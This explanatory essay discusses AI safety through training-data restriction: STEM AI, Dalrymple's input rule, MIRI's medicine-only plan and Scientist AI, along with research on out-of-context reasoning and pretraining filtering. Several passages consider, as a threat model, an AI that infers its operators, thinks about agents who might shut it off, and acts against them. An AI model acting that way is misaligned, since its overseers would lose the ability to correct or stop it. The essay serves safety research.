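Hubinger thinks work on problems such as protein folding could bring enormous economic and medical benefits. But STEM AI could not help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because that requires thinking about people. Its discoveries might also make other powerful AI systems easier to build without making them safer.

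### Inputs that fit any universe

*Side-channels* (2022), a post by David Dalrymple (davidad), proposes a stricter rule for the data. Developers should use only training inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds made of silicon compounds had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early and inaccurate theory. They should also run the program on error-correcting memory, without a clock, a network connection or a source of randomness. Dalrymple argues that these restrictions would prevent a task-specific AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

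Bayes' rule explains why the restriction on inputs would work. If w₁ and w₂ are two possible worlds and D is the training data, then

P(w₁ | D) / P(w₂ | D) = [P(D | w₁) / P(D | w₂)] × [P(w₁) / P(w₂)].

When the data are equally likely in both worlds, the first fraction on the right is 1. The data then give no reason to favour either world, however intelligent the system is.

Self-play in Go meets this condition. Dalrymple also suggests simulated physics with randomly shaped objects, which would be more useful for engineering but might carry more risk. Medicine clearly doesn't meet the condition, since records of human livers are far more likely in a world with humans. Much practical engineering doesn't either, because designing a better chip requires facts about the materials and factories that exist today.

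The restrictions on the program address a different route, the kind by which Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit picked up radio signals that nobody had meant to include. A deterministic program computes the same mathematical function wherever it runs, so its results can't depend on what is happening in the room. Blockchains already run programs this way. Dalrymple thinks AI developers could do the same without giving up much, though he doesn't expect them to do it by default.

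Commenters on the post objected that the function itself can reveal details of the machine that computes it. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. If eight processors each add up part of a list, the rounding errors can reveal how the list was divided. Dalrymple replied that computers anywhere would probably use similar arithmetic, and that much of this would therefore be uninformative.

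Another commenter suggested that a program could learn something from memory errors caused by cosmic rays. Dalrymple cited a rate of 0.2 to 20 errors per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours, so the expected number of errors in the whole run is at most 0.06. Both routes seem minor compared with what ordinary scientific data would reveal about people.

### Medical facts without the papers

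*A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, published in September 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a plan that would allow much more informative data. MIRI wants a halt to frontier AI development, but the plan assumes that a single international project continues and must stop at the first warning sign. A weak AI would read medical papers and rewrite their facts in a special-purpose language. The project would then train a new AI on those facts alone.

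MIRI would not use the papers themselves, because they mention a larger world and contain enough detail to reveal a lot about their authors. It expects some subjects to make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would, including programming, AI research, human psychology, game theory (the study of conflict and cooperation) and decision theory. MIRI hopes that the restricted system might find cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before it showed any of the warning signs that MIRI sees in models from 2024.

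MIRI does not recommend the plan. It calls even the best version extremely dangerous, trusts very few people to run it, and would prefer not to try it.

Much would depend on how well the texts are rewritten. Modern transcription systems have sometimes inserted modern facts into the training texts of vintage models, and a weak AI rewriting papers could likewise let through information about who wrote them. It is also unclear what counts as a bare medical fact. Suppose a drug cures 80% of the people who keep taking it, but half of patients stop because it makes them feel sick. The drug then cures only 40% of the people prescribed it. Doctors need that figure, but it is partly a fact about how people behave.

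### Knowledge without goals

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead propose a *Scientist AI* that would know about people, deception and the effects of its own answers. Its safety would come from having no goals. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given some evidence. It could therefore predict that someone will lie, but it would not lie to bring about an outcome.

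To keep the predictor from acquiring goals, the developers would not train it on the effects of its deployed answers or use those effects to choose between future versions. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, this removes any path from an answer, through its effects on the world, to the training signal. The choice of versions is restricted because Krueger and colleagues found that copying the most successful learners can favour long-term influence. Planning would take place in separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor would serve as a check on the planning.

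A Scientist AI could work on many more problems than STEM AI, including those that involve people. If it did acquire goals, though, it would already know about its operators, whereas a science-only system would first have to discover them. The approaches are compatible, and Hubinger's suggested safeguards for STEM AI also aim to prevent long-term goals. But Bengio and colleagues rely on the training method working, while the other proposals try to provide some protection even if it fails.

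### Could medicine reveal the wider world?

MIRI argues that a restriction on data would not keep a system narrow indefinitely. Its argument has three premises:

- Facts in medicine are "shadows cast by a larger world".
- An AI can't keep getting better at medical reasoning without starting to infer and reason about that world.
- An AI that infers enough of it may work out programming and game theory, and spend time thinking about outside agents who might shut it off.

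Medical facts almost certainly contain evidence about the wider world, but that evidence may fit many different worlds. Suppose that, when writing a table of drug doses, authors who count in tens choose a round decimal number 80% of the time, and authors who count in eights do so 10% of the time. Each independent round dose then multiplies by eight the odds that the authors count in tens rather than eights, and three such doses multiply the odds by 512. But if authors with and without computers would choose the same doses, the table gives no evidence about whether its authors had computers, however many doses it lists.

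Medical data would reveal that humans exist and fall ill, but they are less direct evidence about who runs the AI. A system could know a lot about humans without connecting them to itself, like Perry's shopper, who knew about the trail of sugar but not that he was leaving it. A very capable system might still infer that somebody collected its data, and that the species the data describe in such detail is the most likely candidate.

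Whether better medical prediction requires knowledge of the wider world depends on what the system has to predict. Suppose that 30% of drug trials succeed, and that journals publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. About 56% of published trials are then successes. A system trained on published trials can learn that figure without representing journals at all, in which case it is only *exploiting* their habits. As with MuZero's impatient operator, representing the journals would help only if their habits varied and the input contained some sign of the variation, such as who paid for the trial.

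Richens and Everitt's theorem partly supports MIRI's view, because it shows that a system that makes good decisions however conditions change must have information about the causes of its results. But a system can do well on familiar data with much less of this information. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues, for example, predicted positions almost perfectly without applying Newton's laws consistently. MIRI's premise is more convincing as a claim about where unlimited improvement leads than as a claim about what a system would need to find its first useful drug.

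MIRI also describes how a system could come to model the wider world even if its data contained no traces of it. Harder medical problems require more general intelligence, and a sufficiently intelligent system could work out programming and game theory for itself, as humans did. The octopus rule would not prevent this, because the mathematics of conflict is the same in every universe. A system that met the rule could in principle realise that an unknown agent might interrupt it, although it could not tell whether the agent was human.

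The final step, from inferring outside agents to acting against them, depends on the system's goals. MIRI expects that a large and capable enough system would develop its own goals even with narrow data, which is a separate assumption. Scientist AI aims to prevent such goals from developing.

### Facts that no example states

Language models can infer some facts that no training example states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five hidden cities with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No example said that City 50337 was Paris. After training, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came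 from neighbouring countries.

The researchers call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. The model combines evidence from many training examples and uses the conclusion later, without seeing the examples again or writing out any reasoning. This matters for plans to withhold knowledge because deleting every statement of a fact may leave enough indirect evidence for the model to recover it.

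Other tasks gave mixed results:

- *Coins.* Models learned from individual coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time requires at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The probabilities that the models gave to the two biases revealed which coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.
- *Functions.* GPT-3.5 saw inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, and could then write definitions of most of the simple ones, such as x + 14. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition, and it was only slightly better than the baseline at applying one learned function after another.
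- *Unnamed functions.* Each training example used one of two functions but gave no name for either. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly when asked which two functions it had learned, though still better than the baseline.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, although the two models may also differ in design and fine-tuning.

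These results support MIRI's argument less than they may seem to. The distances determine the answer, since three exact distances are usually enough to locate a point on the globe. GPT-3.5 had also learned about Paris, including its location and food, before it saw the clues, so it only had to connect a new label to that city. A science-only system would have no prior knowledge of its operators to connect to the clues. Its data would not label the operators either, so the poor results with unnamed functions are the closer comparison. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to show the ability in situations that matter for safety.

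*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose risky options, and the models could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. In both cases, the model had already learned from text what it needed to describe the pattern.

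Reaching the operators from medical facts would take several such steps in a row. According to *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), models can learn to chain facts without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. A model that writes out its reasoning can take the steps one at a time, which should make a long chain easier for the model to complete and for people to notice.

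### Removing a subject from pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also tested directly what happens when a model is never trained on a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents about biology that could be used for harm as well as good. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

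The filtered models scored at about chance on questions about the missing subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did about as well as before on unrelated subjects. The gap persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject. At this size, then, the models did not reconstruct the missing facts from the rest of biology.

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original four-option test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

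The models still did well on questions that came with a summary of the relevant paper. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to reason with them, so a search tool could undo much of the restriction.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from training data while trying to keep biology. They hid individual medical words and phrases instead of dropping whole documents. This matters because models can learn from short fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from quotations in English documents.

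Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little ability in biology and showed no loss in other subjects. Dropping whole documents was much less effective, producing a model that predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power.

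Although the filtered models were trained without medical text, probes separated medical from non-medical words almost as well in them as in unfiltered models, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models may simply separate text like their training data from text unlike it. A science-only AI might similarly detect that something lay outside its subject without being able to identify it.

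Filtering may only postpone what a model learns. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld data for individual skills from models of chess, Othello, molecular notation, bracket patterns and web text. One chess model received no explicit training in responding to check, but it ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had. When they later supplied the withheld data, the models needed only a small fraction of what an untrained model would need, and that fraction fell as the models improved. An unrelated rule of equal difficulty took much longer to learn, so the faster learning was not just a general benefit of pretraining.

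This supports MIRI's claim that improvement fills gaps, but so far only for gaps within a domain. Responding to check depends on how the pieces move and what attacks the king, and a program can learn both from the rest of the chess data. Nothing comparable in those data would let it infer that an engineer runs it.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. This does not necessarily contradict Marosi and Antal's result, because Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with unfiltered ones that had also improved. When they measured relearning, larger filtered models needed less new medical text, relative to their original training, to catch up. They also warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models learn from the few examples that a filter misses.

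Filters can remove harmless material as well as miss unwanted material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Blocking words can also damage other abilities. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover an algorithm after being trained to forget it. Suppressing words linked to the algorithms' names lowered average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on a programming test and 6.0 on a mathematics test.

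Scientific models allow a more precise comparison between what a filter removes and what a model infers anyway. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) leaves some families of viruses out of training and measures

Δ = CE(filtered) − CE(full),

where CE is the average error in predicting hidden parts of a protein sequence. A large Δ for the removed families would show that the model had lost that knowledge, and a small one that related proteins had largely made up for it. A rise in Δ for families that stayed in the training data would show collateral damage.

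Knowledge of operators would be harder to remove than knowledge of a branch of biology, because people appear in almost everything people write. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. They expect it to work less well for *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, which don't require precise knowledge.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that filtering can also affect propensities. A model trained on data filtered to remove discussion of AI showed less misaligned behaviour than an unfiltered one. But adding examples of AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training tokens, reduced misaligned behaviour much more. For a language model, supplying good examples may therefore work better than trying to remove all discussion of AI.

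### Delay and usefulness

A restriction that eventually fails could still be worth having. If a medical AI found important treatments before it inferred anything about its operators, the project could stop there. This is the hope behind MIRI's plan, and the filtering experiments make it plausible that such inferences could be delayed substantially.

But the restriction could delay warning signs without delaying the danger. An AI that has never heard of people can't threaten them or argue against a shutdown, even if it has acquired goals of its own. The first visible sign might come only after it had inferred its operators' existence, when it was already far more capable than the language models that show such signs today. The AI's failure to mention people wouldn't show that the restriction had prevented dangerous goals from forming, so developers would need other evidence.

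A model trained only on mathematics should stay within its domain longer than one trained on medicine. A theorem is true in every universe, so problems generated by a fixed procedure could come close to meeting Dalrymple's rule. Published proofs would not, because their notation and choice of topics reflect the people who wrote them, though these are much weaker clues than data about human bodies. However, a model that knows only mathematics can't be used to determine whether a drug is safe.

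An AI that does useful research tends to learn about the world outside science. To choose the next experiment, it has to know what equipment a laboratory has, how long a test takes and what it costs. Developers could limit the AI to theory and leave the experiments to people, but the results those people enter would still depend on their instruments and budgets. Their questions would also carry information about the outside world. For example, a sudden run of requests about one virus would be good evidence of an outbreak, even if no request mentioned a patient.
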